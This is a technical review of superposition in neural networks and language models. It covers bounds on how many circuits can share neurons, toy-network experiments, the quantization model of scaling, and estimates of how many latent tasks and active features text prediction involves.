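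Sparsity cannot raise this limit, which already holds when only two input features are active, but it does determine how close a network can get to it. Adler and Shavit describe a network that comes within a logarithmic factor of the limit and makes no errors, provided that the number of active features stays constant as the network grows. Allowing v active features multiplies the required network size by a factor on the order of v × 2^v × log m. Going from two active features to ten makes v × 2^v about 1,300 times as large. They do not prove that every network must grow this much, and other constructions grow less.

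Some sparsity seems necessary. Adler and Shavit point out that if a single layer could compute these gates in even mild superposition for all inputs, the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture would be false. According to this widely believed conjecture, no algorithm can find a perpendicular pair in a large collection of vectors much faster than by checking every pair.

### From gates to whole circuits

Most tasks in a language model need more than one gate. A more general construction therefore takes T small networks, each with s neurons per layer, and fits them into one large network with d neurons per layer. If Ts is greater than d, the small networks must share neurons.

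The construction copies each circuit neuron into several neurons of the large network. It assigns the copies so that any two neurons from different circuits share at most one neuron of the large network. The network reads a circuit neuron's value by averaging its copies. If another active circuit corrupts one copy out of six, for example, the average moves by a sixth of the error.

The noise builds up in two steps. In the first layer, the z active circuits add noise to the inactive circuits that share their neurons. An inactive circuit should read zero, but the mean square of its reading is about zs/d. The z active circuits, with s neurons each, have about zs active values, so this is the same interference as in storage, where k active features gave a variance of k/d.

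In the next layer, the weights of each inactive circuit multiply its false reading and write the result to that circuit's neurons. Some of these neurons also belong to active circuits. In mean square, a fraction s/d of the noise from one inactive circuit reaches any given active circuit. There are about T inactive circuits, so the total is

T × (s/d) × (zs/d) = zTs²/d²

T matters much more for computation than for storage because the noise in the second layer grows in proportion to the total number of circuits, while the interference between stored features hardly depends on how many features the layer holds.

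If noise could also travel from one inactive circuit to another, its mean square would be multiplied by about Ts/d at every layer, which is greater than 1 whenever circuits share neurons. The construction prevents this with a threshold that keeps a neuron at zero when it receives only a little noise, so noise can pass only through neurons that an active circuit is using. The mean squared error in the active circuits then grows in proportion to the number of layers.

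If the typical error must stay below the signal, the limit on the number of circuits is about

T ≈ d²/(zs²)

A guarantee for every circuit on every input is stricter. There are roughly T^z ways to choose the z active circuits, and the most unlucky choice produces an error about √(2z ln T) times the typical one. Its square is larger by a factor of order z ln T. Leaving out the logarithm, the worst-case limit is about

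T ≈ d²/(z²s²)

The table gives both limits for d = 16,384 and s = 16. Separate neurons would accommodate 1,024 circuits in every row.

| Active circuits (z) | Worst-case limit on T | Average-case limit on T |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,050,000 | 1,050,000 |
| 10 | 10,500 | 105,000 |
| 32 | 1,024 | 33,000 |
| 100 | 105 | 10,500 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,050 |

When more than about 32 circuits are active, the worst-case guarantee for sharing neurons is no better than for giving each circuit its own, which would also remove the interference. In general, the threshold is z = √(d/s), so making the layer four times as wide only doubles it. If the measure is average-case error instead, sharing remains worthwhile up to z = d/s, or about 1,000 active circuits.

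At this size, including the logarithm reduces the worst-case limit at z = 10 from 10,500 to about 1,400, and sharing stops being worthwhile at around 12 active circuits instead of 32. Both limits shrink as the circuits become deeper, because noise accumulates over the layers.

The average-case limit is probably the more relevant one, as it is for storage, but it assumes that different circuits have unrelated weights. Circuits that do similar work may produce errors that add up instead of partly cancelling, and text tends to activate related tasks together.

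The number of features a layer can store grows exponentially with its width, but the number of circuits it can compute does not. If ten circuits of 16 neurons each are active, up to 160 circuit neurons can be active at once. By the formula for random directions, a layer of width 16,384 can store about 360,000 features with that many active, which is enough for roughly 23,000 circuits. That is only about twice the worst-case limit for computing. If the width doubles, the storage limit rises to 130 billion features, while the computing limit rises only fourfold, to 42,000 circuits. A huge number of available directions therefore does not imply that a model can run a huge number of independent computations.

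The first published version of this construction, from 2024, had a serious mistake in its treatment of deep networks. It embedded the circuits along random directions. Its calculation was correct for a single layer, but the noise grew too fast from one layer to the next. A 2025 correction introduced the sparse assignment of neurons described above and kept the main conclusion that the number of circuits that fit into a network depends on its number of weights, not its number of neurons. Up to logarithmic factors, the circuits together can have no more weights than the large network, which agrees with Adler and Shavit's counting argument.

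The corrected version also predicts that each circuit in a real network should use only a small fraction of the neurons, because any connection that transmits a signal can also transmit noise. Many neurons can still be active at once. About 20 per cent of the neurons in GPT-2's layers are active on a given token, far more than in the construction, but a network can also block noise with neurons that are on. For example, the difference between two ReLUs with different thresholds is constant once both are active, so small changes in the input no longer affect it.

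### A test with 557 circuits

A test of the corrected construction used a network whose weights were set by hand rather than trained. The network had 1,000 neurons per layer and contained 557 circuits of four neurons each, a little more than twice the 250 that would fit without sharing neurons. Each circuit rotated a two-dimensional vector of length 1 by its own fixed angle, five times in a row. Two of its four neurons held the vector, and the other two held a switch that indicated whether the circuit was active. The switch removed errors below 0.25 at each step.

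Even this modest amount of sharing was difficult. A circuit with an error of 1 does no better than always guessing zero. The average error stayed below 1 for four rotations with one circuit active, and for three rotations with two or three active. The worst circuits failed sooner. All 557 circuits stayed below 1 for two rotations with one active, but for only one rotation with two active. With three active, at least one circuit failed on the first rotation for some input.

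The worst-case formula would allow about 6,900 circuits with three active, more than ten times as many as the test network contained. Part of the discrepancy comes from the constants and logarithms that the formula omits. The rest comes from what the researchers call a seizure, in which noise switches on a neuron that should be silent, and that neuron adds more noise, which switches on others. The error calculation assumes that noise never switches on a silent neuron, so during a seizure the errors grow much faster than the theory predicts.

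The theory matched the measurements only when Ts²/d² was below about 0.004. At this width, that means at most 250 circuits, the same number that would fit without sharing neurons. If the same threshold applied to the larger example, with 16,384 neurons and circuits of 16, it would allow about 4,200 circuits, four times as many as would fit without sharing. This is an extrapolation from a small network with no more than three active circuits.

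The test is good evidence against the idea that a network can easily run a vast number of independent, multi-step computations in shared neurons, but it does not show that such sharing is impossible. The network had no dedicated error-correction layers, and the researchers chose a general method over one designed for rotations. Specialised designs can do better. *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, 2026) mentions a hand-designed network by Gibson that makes no errors, provided exactly one circuit is active on each input. The researchers who ran the test now suspect, though they present this as speculation, that a model such as GPT-2 may not contain many more independent circuits than neurons, and that facts with the same answer may share one lookup.

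### What trained networks learn

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Experiments with small networks have had conflicting results on whether it does.

In *Compressed Computation*, Newgas (2025) trained a network with a single layer of 1,000 neurons to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs of 100 yes-or-no features. Exactly three features were active in each input. A second set of weights read out the answers. The training loss gave extra weight to the rare cases in which one or both features of a pair were active.

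The network learned the task, but its circuits were dense. Every neuron was substantially connected to every feature and contributed to every answer. Each neuron's weights took only two values, typically about 0.1 for three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the rest, in no apparent pattern.

To see how this computes an AND, divide the neurons into groups according to their weights for two particular features, and suppose that each neuron also has a bias of 0.05. Ignoring the other features, the groups respond as follows:

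| Active features | Both weights positive | First positive, second negative | First negative, second positive | Both weights negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| First only | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| Second only | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Both | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the two outer columns, subtracting the two inner ones and multiplying by 4 gives 1 if both features are active and 0 otherwise. The other active feature adds noise to each neuron, but averaging over the many neurons in each group removes most of it.

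Newgas estimates that the variance of this noise grows as k²/d for k active features. For the sparse construction of Hänni and colleagues, it grows as k/√d, divided by a power of log m. The dense circuit is therefore more accurate when the layer is wide enough and few features are active. Each of its neurons is noisier, but it averages over many more of them. Training also included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours circuits spread across many neurons.

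Newgas concludes that researchers should not assume that a circuit is a small subset of a network's connections. The evidence is clear for this toy task, but it does not refute the sparse constructions for deeper networks. The inputs and outputs were not in superposition, and the network computed in only one layer, so it never had to limit noise from an earlier layer. The experiment was also too small to distinguish the two designs. With 100 features and 1,000 neurons, Hänni and colleagues' formula gives a connection probability of 0.67 (using natural logarithms), so even their "sparse" circuit would connect each feature to about two-thirds of the neurons on average.

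Hänni and colleagues proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights also makes every AND readable. Newgas confirmed that a network whose first layer was frozen at random values learned a similar readout. A probe for a combination of two features may therefore succeed even if training produced no circuit to compute that combination.

The dense circuit also needs sparse inputs. With ten or more active features, training began to produce much cruder solutions, especially when the layer had no more neurons than features. In one of these solutions, the network returned roughly 0.4 times the number of active features in the pair instead of computing their AND.

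Braun and colleagues introduced another toy model, which appeared to show that training could produce computation in superposition on a different task. The network had to apply a ReLU to each of 100 inputs, most of them zero, using only 50 neurons. It achieved a lower error than a network that computes 50 of the functions perfectly and ignores the rest. In *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026) traced this advantage to an unintended effect of the model's architecture, which mixed a small amount of every input into the target for every other input. The network lowered its error by learning this mixture. When Bhagat and colleagues removed the mixing, the advantage on sparse inputs disappeared. A network trained with the mixing and then trained further without it quickly returned to the error of computing only 50 functions.

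Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then obtained the intended result by changing how the loss penalised errors. They removed the mixing and trained the same kind of network, with 50 neurons for 100 functions and an average of two active inputs. Trained on the usual squared error, the network computed half of the functions and ignored the others. Trained on the fourth power of the error, it computed all 100 about equally well. By the fourth-power measure, ignoring half of the functions was about 28 times worse than computing them all this way. The other exponents they tried above 2, from 2.5 to 8, had the same effect.

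The circuits in this network were sparse. Each input strongly activated only five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve inputs. To check that these sets of neurons identified the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the values that one input produced and placed them on the neurons of another input with a set of the same size, and the network's largest output was always the one for the second input. They see this as an instance of the sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues had proposed, although the match is inexact because the task involves continuous numbers instead of logical values.

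The choice of loss matters for the same reason as it does for storage, because squared error adds up many tiny errors, whereas higher powers of the error mostly penalise large ones. A language model trains on neither kind of loss, so we cannot tell from these experiments which solution it would learn.

Noise from earlier layers may also encourage sparse circuits. In preliminary experiments, one of the researchers behind the 557-circuit test found that networks with a single layer of computation connected their circuits sparsely only when she added noise to their inputs. This would help explain the dense circuits Newgas found. A lack of noise cannot be the whole explanation, because Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's single-layer network learned a sparse code from clean inputs.

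Some indirect evidence suggests that language models suppress this kind of noise. Hänni and colleagues cite, as weak evidence, an experiment on the smallest GPT-2 model in which small changes to an activation hardly affected the output, as one would expect if later layers corrected errors. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites newer experiments by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim that found signs of error correction for specific features in large language models. A network that computes in superposition needs error correction, but a network could also have it for other reasons.

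In all of these toy networks, the experimenters chose how many inputs were active. The main results of Newgas and of Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim come from data with only about two or three inputs active at once, and nobody knows whether text is comparably sparse. The researchers who proposed the general construction for circuits said in 2024 that they did not know whether real data is sparse in a way that would lead a network to learn sparsely active circuits. Hänni and colleagues say it is an open question whether even a significant fraction of features are sparse, and suggest that real networks may partly rely on dense, compositional codes.

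## How many latent tasks does predicting text involve?

Nobody knows how many latent tasks text prediction involves, and there is no agreed way to tell where one task ends and the next begins. A great deal of specialised knowledge clearly helps in predicting text. But concluding from this that a model shares its dimensions among thousands or millions of rarely used tasks requires several more steps of argument.

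### The argument from the number of tasks

The argument has three premises:

1. Predicting text well takes a very large number of separate skills and pieces of knowledge.
2. Each of them helps on only a small share of tokens.
3. They outnumber the dimensions or neurons available.

According to one argument, a language model must share dimensions and neurons among tasks it rarely uses. Garg and colleagues use a version of this argument to support superposition.

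The first premise is easy to support with examples. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, point out that continuing a conversation between two physicists takes some physics, and continuing "2534 + 7261 =" takes arithmetic. The premise would still be false if these abilities were not separate. A model might improve by refining one general representation a little everywhere, which would leave no distinct tasks to count. *Neural scaling laws rooted in the data distribution* offers a theory that allows for both possibilities. The examples in a dataset may lie on a smooth, low-dimensional surface that larger models approximate more finely, or they may fall into discrete clusters of very unequal size.

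The second premise would fail if most of the benefit came from skills that apply nearly everywhere, such as basic grammar. Such skills exist, but some facts help on only one token in a million, so the premise is probably true of most tasks if we define tasks narrowly. As with features, though, many tasks could be active at once even if each is rare.

The third premise is about the tasks that a model learns, which may be far fewer than the tasks that would help it predict text. It also depends on how we measure the model's capacity. The largest Pythia model that Michaud and colleagues tested has 32 layers of 16,384 neurons each. If every task took 16 neurons in a single layer, the whole model could fit about 33,000 tasks without sharing any neurons. A few thousand tasks would exceed the width of the activation, but the model would not have to compute them in superposition.

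Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion follows only if each task needs its own directions or neurons. A compositional code would let tasks share them. For example, if one mechanism can look up the capital of any country, the model does not need a separate circuit for each of 200 capitals.

### What counts as one task?

All three premises depend on what counts as one task. There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers. A model that memorised their sums would have 81 million tasks, while a model that added digit by digit would have one, or perhaps a handful if adding two digits and carrying count separately. Both models could predict the same text equally well. T therefore depends on how the model computes its predictions, and we cannot find it by studying text alone.

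Combinations of skills raise the same difficulty. Lecture slides from Stanford (2026) list "Michael", "Jordan" and "Michael Jordan" as three features one might look for. Recognising the basketball player could be a separate task or a combination of two simpler ones. A model with 1,000 basic skills has about 166 million combinations of three. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) cites a theory by Arora and Goyal in which a falling loss implies that a model improves at single skills and at combinations of them at the same time. If the model gets better at combinations by reusing its basic skills, then T is 1,000, even though the model can do many more things than that.

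Michaud and colleagues define their unit, the quantum, as an indivisible computational module, which might retrieve a fact or implement an algorithm. The interview *Eric Michaud on the quantization model of neural scaling* describes quanta as the smallest clusters for simple subtasks. Neither description includes a way to recognise that a module is indivisible. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* objects that researchers can identify quanta only after the fact, and that the quanta they find often do not correspond to skills that people can interpret.

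For the question of sharing, a sensible unit is a piece of computation that has weights of its own and can be active while other pieces are not. Changing the unit then has two different effects:

- **Parts that always run together.** Suppose that we split every task into ten such parts. T and z both rise tenfold, and each part uses a tenth of the neurons. The ratio of z to T stays the same, and so does the average-case limit from the previous section, under which T × z × s² must stay below d².
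- **Alternatives that never run together.** Suppose instead that we split "recall a capital" into 200 facts, one of which is active at a time. T rises and z does not, so the tasks look much sparser, although nothing in the model has changed.

An impressive ratio of total to active tasks may therefore only show that someone divided the tasks finely.

### The quantization model

Michaud and colleagues gave the argument its main quantitative form. They wanted to explain why a language model's average loss falls smoothly as a power law when the model grows, even though particular abilities sometimes appear suddenly. They call latent tasks "quanta" and assume that a model either learns a quantum or does not, that it learns the most useful quanta first, and that the frequencies with which predicting text requires them follow a power law.

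Rank the tasks from most to least common, and let p(r) be the share of tokens that need the task of rank r. The model assumes that

p(r) = r^−(1+α) / ζ

where ζ is the constant that makes all the shares add up to 1. For α = 0.1, ζ is about 10.6. The most common task then helps on 9 per cent of tokens, the thousandth on one token in 21,000, and the millionth on one in 42 million.

Suppose that a token has an average loss of b if the model has not learned the task it needs, and a lower average loss of a if it has. A model that has learned the n most common tasks has an average loss of

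a + (b − a) × [p(n+1) + p(n+2) + …]

Replacing the sum in brackets with an integral gives about n^−α / (αζ), so the reducible loss (the part above a) is proportional to n^−α. With α = 0.1, doubling the number of learned tasks cuts the reducible loss by about 7 per cent (2^−0.1 ≈ 0.933), and halving it takes 1,024 times as many tasks.

To relate this to model size, Michaud and colleagues assume that every task takes the same number of parameters. The number of tasks learned is then proportional to the number of parameters, and the loss falls with the same exponent α. They also assume that learning a task requires some minimum number of examples. A training set of D tokens contains D × p(r) examples of the task of rank r, so the rank of the last task learned grows as D^(1/(1+α)). The loss then falls as D^(−α/(1+α)), which is D^(−0.091) when α is 0.1. The derivation does not depend closely on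 the two losses being constant. If the loss on an unlearned task is higher for rarer tasks, the result is still a power law apart from a logarithmic correction.

The length of the tail of rare tasks depends heavily on α. For the first six Pythia models, Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 for the average loss. Fits that first subtract an estimate of the unavoidable loss give much higher values, such as 0.34 in the widely used Chinchilla scaling law from 2022. The table gives the share of tokens that would still depend on an unlearned task.

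| Tasks learned | Tokens that need another task, α = 0.1 | Tokens that need another task, α = 0.34 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 47% | 8% |
| 1,000,000 | 24% | 0.8% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 12% | 0.07% |

Tasks beyond the first million matter for a quarter of all text if the smaller exponent is right, but hardly matter if the larger one is. We can't determine which is right from a power law in the loss unless we also know how much of the loss is unavoidable.

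The model also assumes that exactly one task is active on each token (z = 1), because the shares add up to 1. Michaud and colleagues call such tokens monogenic, by analogy with traits that depend on a single gene. *Position* (2025) describes a related scaling model by Nam and colleagues, which also assumes that skills are mutually exclusive. These models show how a long tail of tasks could produce a scaling law, but they can't be evidence that few tasks are active at once, because they assume that only one is.

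### A toy world with one task per input

Michaud and colleagues first tested the theory on artificial data. Each input consisted of 500 control bits and 100 task bits. Exactly one control bit was set to 1, and its position specified which of 500 subtasks the network had to perform. Each subtask was to report whether a particular set of three task bits contained an odd number of ones. The subtask frequencies followed a power law with α = 0.4. The networks had a single hidden layer of 10 to 500 neurons.

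On each subtask, a network made no progress until it was large enough or had enough data, and then it improved abruptly. It learned common subtasks earlier than rare ones, with some exceptions. Average performance over all 500 subtasks followed a smooth power law, so the proposed mechanism works on data of this kind.

Rare subtasks took longer to learn, but not by as much as the theory predicts, so the loss fell faster during training, with an exponent of 0.45 instead of 0.29. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) notes that the quantization model usually underestimates this exponent, although it predicts the exponent for parameters well. The paper proposes an alternative in which skills are learned one after another. In this alternative, the time needed to learn n skills is proportional to n with some common training methods.

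The experiment's single control bit matters for the sparsity assumption because it gives every input one task by design, which is the easiest case for sharing neurons. Real text has no control bits, and predicting a token can depend on grammar, topic and a particular fact at once.

### Looking for quanta in a language model

Michaud and colleagues tracked the loss on individual tokens across Pythia language models with 19 million to 6.4 billion non-embedding parameters. For some tokens, which they call monogenic, the loss dropped at one particular model size. For most tokens, it improved at several sizes, which suggests that several quanta contribute to the prediction. They call these tokens polygenic. So if quanta exist, the assumption that z = 1 is wrong for most text.

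The other possibility is that quanta do not exist. Michaud and colleagues say that discreteness is probably their riskiest assumption, and that a smooth process might explain gradual improvement more simply than many overlapping steps. The sudden drops could also be noise, because the researchers did only one training run at each size. Later work gives discreteness some support. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites a study by Kangaslahti and colleagues, who split a language model's loss by groups of examples and found breakthroughs that do not show in the average. It also cites evidence that models learn component tasks before the tasks composed of them, which conflicts with treating quanta as independent.

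Michaud and colleagues also tried to find the quanta themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted confidently and correctly, excluding those it could predict by copying an earlier phrase. For each token they computed the gradient, which measures how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. They then grouped the tokens into 400 clusters by gradient similarity, because tokens that rely on the same circuit should have similar gradients. Many of the clusters made sense. One consisted of different numbers that each continued a numerical sequence. In a second model, trained on children's stories, one cluster contained commas after phrases such as "a few moments later".

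Michaud and colleagues chose the number 400 themselves, so it is not an estimate of T. They repeated the analysis with other numbers because they had no way to know the right one. The number 400 is also smaller than this Pythia model's width of 512. The method puts each token into exactly one cluster, which again assumes one task per token, an assumption Michaud and colleagues call likely unrealistic.

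Michaud and colleagues used the clusters to test the power law. If the loss falls with an exponent of 0.083, cluster sizes plotted against their ranks on logarithmic scales should have a slope of about −1.08. The measured slope was −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more, so they regard the result as compatible with the theory. The test is weak, because a slope of −1.34, which would follow from the Chinchilla exponent, fits just as well. The same method also gave a slope of −1.1 on the artificial task, where the true slope was −1.4. In addition, most clusters consisted of tokens with the same next word or symbol, and word frequencies in ordinary text already have a slope close to −1. The cluster sizes might therefore reflect how common the words are and reveal little about the skills used to predict them.

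### Scaling without a long tail

Scaling laws are weaker evidence for a long tail of tasks because there are other ways to explain a power law in the loss. One theory from 2025 derives similar scaling from the geometry of superposition. It compares weak and strong superposition in a toy model much like that of Elhage and colleagues. When superposition is weak, the network represents only the most common features, without interference. The loss then depends on the features the network leaves out and follows a power law if the feature frequencies do, which is close to the quantization model.

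When superposition is strong, the network represents every feature, and the loss comes from overlaps between their directions. The squared overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/d, and so does the loss, for a wide range of feature frequencies. The theory therefore requires more features than dimensions, but not a long tail of rare ones. In similar toy networks, superposition also makes the loss fall as a power law during training, with an exponent near 1 regardless of the data's statistics.

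The same researchers examined four families of open language models, focusing on the matrix that converts the final activation into predictions. This matrix has one direction for each token in the vocabulary. The models represented all the tokens, the overlaps between these directions shrank with the width d as the theory predicts, and the loss was roughly proportional to 1/d. This is also consistent with the Chinchilla law. If depth grows in proportion to width, the number of parameters grows as the cube of the width, so a loss proportional to 1/d has a parameter exponent of 1/3, very close to Chinchilla's 0.34.

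This is good evidence that the directions for output tokens are in superposition, but we can't learn much from it about latent tasks. Vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens, so their directions have to overlap in a layer with a few thousand dimensions, however many latent tasks there are. The output matrix also doesn't show how many circuits helped choose the next token.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives a scaling law without assuming separate skills or overlapping directions. It starts from the power law in word frequencies, derives how vocabulary grows as a text gets longer, and assumes that the information in a passage grows in a similar way. The scaling law then follows from limits on data, parameters and computing power. Since such different premises lead to the same kind of curve, a smooth scaling law is compatible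 with a long tail of tasks but is weak evidence for one.

### Two models with the same parameters but different shapes

Katta (2024), in *On Implications of Scaling Laws on Feature Superposition*, argues from scaling laws that two popular assumptions can't both be true. One is that superposition of sparse linear features is a complete theory of how models represent features. The other is universality, which Katta takes to mean that two models with the same training data and equal performance learn identical features.

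The argument compares two models with the same number of parameters. Parameters grow roughly with the square of the width times the number of layers, so a model with twice the width needs a quarter of the layers and has half as many neurons. In their 2020 paper establishing scaling laws for language models, Kaplan and colleagues found that changing the shape in this way hardly affects the loss. Universality then implies that the two models have learned the same features. If each model divides these features among its layers, the wide one must fit twice as many features per neuron. More superposition requires sparser features, but sparsity depends on the data, which are the same for both models. Katta concludes that at least one of the assumptions needs revision.

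The contradiction arises only if the narrow model is already close to its limit. Katta treats a lower bound on the necessary width as an equation, which assumes that layers are always at their limit. Suppose the narrow model has a million features in a layer of width 4,096, with ten active. The earlier formula for linear readout allows up to 37. Each layer of the wide model has four million features, with 40 active, and a width of 8,192, which allows up to 67. Both models are therefore well below their limits. The wide model exceeds its limit only if the narrow one has more than about 17 active features per layer, so this argument, too, depends on how many features are active.

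Two other steps are also doubtful. Transformers pass information from layer to layer, so the same feature can appear in many layers. If every layer carried all the features, the wide model would need less superposition than the deep one, not more. The models' performance is also less equal than it seems. In one of Kaplan and colleagues' comparisons, a model with 6 layers of width 4,288 came within 3 per cent of the loss of a model with 48 layers of width 1,600. By their own scaling law, reducing the loss by 3 per cent takes about 50 per cent more parameters, so the two models could easily have learned different things. Strict universality is doubtful anyway, because small networks trained on the same arithmetic task can learn different algorithms with equally low loss.

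Katta is right that the limits on storage and computation don't match. The note suggests that the number of features might have to grow with the square of the width, but calls this a crude fix that would need a new compression scheme. Such a scheme exists for tasks, because the number of circuits that can share neurons grows with the square of the width if the number of active circuits stays fixed. Counting tasks instead of features per neuron therefore removes some of the mismatch.

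### Rough estimates of T

No one seems to have directly estimated T for a real language model. Recent work has mostly extended the quantization model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026), for example, uses it to derive how the loss depends on parameters and data together. In that account, repeated passes over the same text do not create new rare skills, so the number of unique tokens limits how many skills a model can learn. In artificial settings, researchers choose the number themselves. *How much superposition is there* describes a benchmark with 16,000 features in 768 dimensions, a number its designers chose to keep the model fast.

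Estimates from the quantization model's formula vary widely with α and with the number of examples a task needs. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens. If a task needs 1,000 examples, that is enough to learn about 6 million tasks when α is 0.1 and about 800,000 when α is 0.34. A threshold of 100 or 100,000 examples is no less plausible, which widens the range to between 27,000 and 48 million tasks. Nearly all of this range lies above the 33,000 tasks that the largest of these Pythia models could fit without sharing neurons, which gives the third premise some support if tasks are discrete. But the formula only describes how many tasks the data is sufficient for learning. The smallest Pythia model has 19 million parameters, or about three for each of 6 million tasks, so a model of that size must either learn far fewer tasks or use the same weights for many of them.

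## How much do latent tasks overlap on a single input?

Latent tasks almost certainly overlap a good deal on ordinary text, although nobody has counted them. Many are active on the same token, which raises the number of active tasks z and the active count k. Many also share parts, so a model needs fewer directions and circuits than there are tasks, and each part is active more often than any single task that uses it. Both kinds of overlap make a model less sparse than a list of rare topics and facts suggests.

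### One word in a French letter

Suppose that a programmer has pasted a French legal letter into a comment in a Python file. The letter is dated 12 March and demands that a Monsieur Durand pay a debt "avant le 5" (before the 5th). The next word is probably "avril". At this point, at least eight kinds of information help to predict the rest of the text:

| Information | What it helps to predict | How long it stays relevant |
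|---|---|---|
| The language is French | Vocabulary, accents and agreement | The whole letter |
| The genre is a legal demand | Formal phrases | The whole letter |
| The syntax calls for a month | The next word | One token |
| A quotation is open | A closing quotation mark, then a return to English | Until the quotation ends |
| The text is a code comment | A comment sign at the start of each line | Until the comment ends |
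| Durand owes and someone else is owed | "Vous" for one and "nous" for the other | The whole letter |
| The letter dates from 12 March | April, because 5 March has passed | Until the last date |
| The argument has reached the demand | A threat of legal action if he does not pay | A few sentences |

Only about half of these affect the next word. The others matter later, and a transformer does not have to carry them all in every activation, because attention lets it retrieve information from earlier tokens. The details about Durand could stay in the activations for his name until they are needed. A passage can therefore involve many more tasks than are active on any one token.

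Eight active tasks would be consistent with the sparsity assumption, but most rows of the table combine several narrower features. French, for example, involves gender agreement, elision and verb endings. If each row stood for five features, 40 would be active, slightly more than the 37 that a linear readout can handle in a layer of width 4,096 with a million features. Forty active circuits would also exceed the 32 or so at which the worst-case guarantee for sharing neurons stops being useful. But five is an arbitrary figure, and we cannot determine by listing tasks by hand whether a token has eight active features or eighty, or how strong each one is.

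Many features can be active at once even if each word adds only a little information, because most of the items in the table last for many tokens. If each token switches on two new features and each feature stays on for an average of 30 tokens, then an average of 60 features are active at any time. The average number of active features is the number that switch on per token multiplied by the average number of tokens they stay on. Each feature can still be rare. If letters of this kind start once in ten million tokens and run for 300 tokens, a feature for them is active on only 3 in 100,000 tokens.

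### Interference that repeats

In the letter, the features for French, legal language and the open quotation stay on together for hundreds of tokens, so they add the same interference to the reading of an absent feature each time. The earlier calculations for random combinations instead treat interference as noise that changes from token to token.

When 20 persistent features are active at full strength in the example layer, the most affected of a million absent features has a false reading of about 0.37 throughout the letter. Averaging over tokens does not remove this error. The same applies to circuits that regularly run together.

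Training can respond to an error that repeats, and the overlap is sometimes useful. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) studied this by recording which of the 10,000 most frequent words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, excluding function words, occurred in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained the toy network of Elhage and colleagues to compress these 10,000 yes-or-no values into far fewer dimensions and reconstruct them.

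In the simplest case, two words always occur together and can share one dimension, each with a direction of length 1/√2. When both occur, the reading for the first is 1/2 from the word itself plus 1/2 from its partner's interference, which adds up to the correct value of 1. Prieto and colleagues show that a linear readout is exact for any number of features, however many are active, as long as the data lie within a space that has no more dimensions than the layer.

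So features can outnumber dimensions without being sparse, as long as they are strongly correlated. But unusual combinations cause errors; for example, if the first word occurs without its partner, both words have a reading of 1/2.

Real text only roughly fits into a low-dimensional space, and the trained networks combined the low-dimensional solution with filtering out interference using a ReLU. With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings had similar directions. With 800, this clustering was weaker, but it returned when training included weight decay. Weight decay favors the low-dimensional solution because its total squared length is only the number of dimensions, while filtering requires directions of length about 1 for all 10,000 words, for a total of about 10,000. The ReLU still removed some of the interference that did not help.

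These networks stored words rather than predicting text, so we cannot assume that the same tradeoff occurs in language models. But the result shows that when features occur in regular groups, the number of active features is a poor guide to how much they interfere. A layer might handle 60 active features that usually occur together better than 30 in an unfamiliar combination.

### Does the active count grow over a text?

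Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) argue in *Priors in Time* that the number of concepts a model uses grows over a text, and that SAEs wrongly assume it is constant. A model has little context at the first word of a document, but three hundred words later it could be using information about the language, the genre, the people and the argument so far.

Lubana and colleagues examined activations from two open language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each position in the text, they took activations from many different texts, scaled them to length 1, and calculated the average squared overlap between pairs. The reciprocal of this average indicates how many directions the activations fill. For example, it is 100 if the activations are spread evenly over 100 perpendicular directions. In both models, this number rose steadily with position. When they shuffled the positions within each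 text, it stayed almost flat.

This is good evidence that activations become more varied as texts go on, but only weak evidence that more features are active on each token. If every activation contained exactly one feature, drawn from 50 equally common features at an early position and from 500 at a later one, the measured number would still rise from about 50 to about 500. Texts that begin similarly and then turn to different subjects could produce this pattern. The shuffled texts don't show which explanation is right, because shuffling removes any effect of position, whatever its cause.

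The SAE training objective adds up a separate penalty for each token. Lubana and colleagues show mathematically that this amounts to assuming that the latents on each token are independent of those on other tokens and follow the same distribution. Under that assumption, the number of active latents has the same distribution at the fifth token as at the five-hundredth.

How restrictive this is depends on the type of SAE. An SAE that only penalises the sum of its latents can use more of them late in a text if that reduces the error enough. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest latents and sets the rest to zero, so it can't do this. If nearby activations vary in at least K directions, it has to represent some neighbouring activations with different sets of latents, even when its reconstruction is accurate.

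The evidence for persistence from token to token is more direct. Lubana and colleagues found that a weighted sum of the previous 500 tokens' activations could reproduce up to 80 per cent of an activation's variance. Some of this would happen by chance, since 500 unrelated directions span about 12 per cent of the dimensions in a layer of width 4,096, and activations from different texts also resemble each other. Even so, much of what an activation contains seems to carry over from the context.

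They then built an alternative to the SAE that splits each activation into a part it can predict from the context and a new part, and requires only the new part to be sparse. On web text, its reconstruction error equalled that of the best of three ordinary SAEs. The predictable part made up about 80 per cent of the reconstruction by size, but on its own it explained only 17 per cent of the variance, against 66 per cent for the new part. One would expect this if activations consisted of a large component that changes slowly and a smaller one that differs from token to token.

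We can't infer the number of active latents from this result. Lubana and colleagues chose not to limit how many latents could be active in the slow, predictable part, so its density is an assumption of the method. They also found that a few underlying directions could produce the pattern of similarities in this part. It could therefore consist of hundreds of features or a handful of strong ones.

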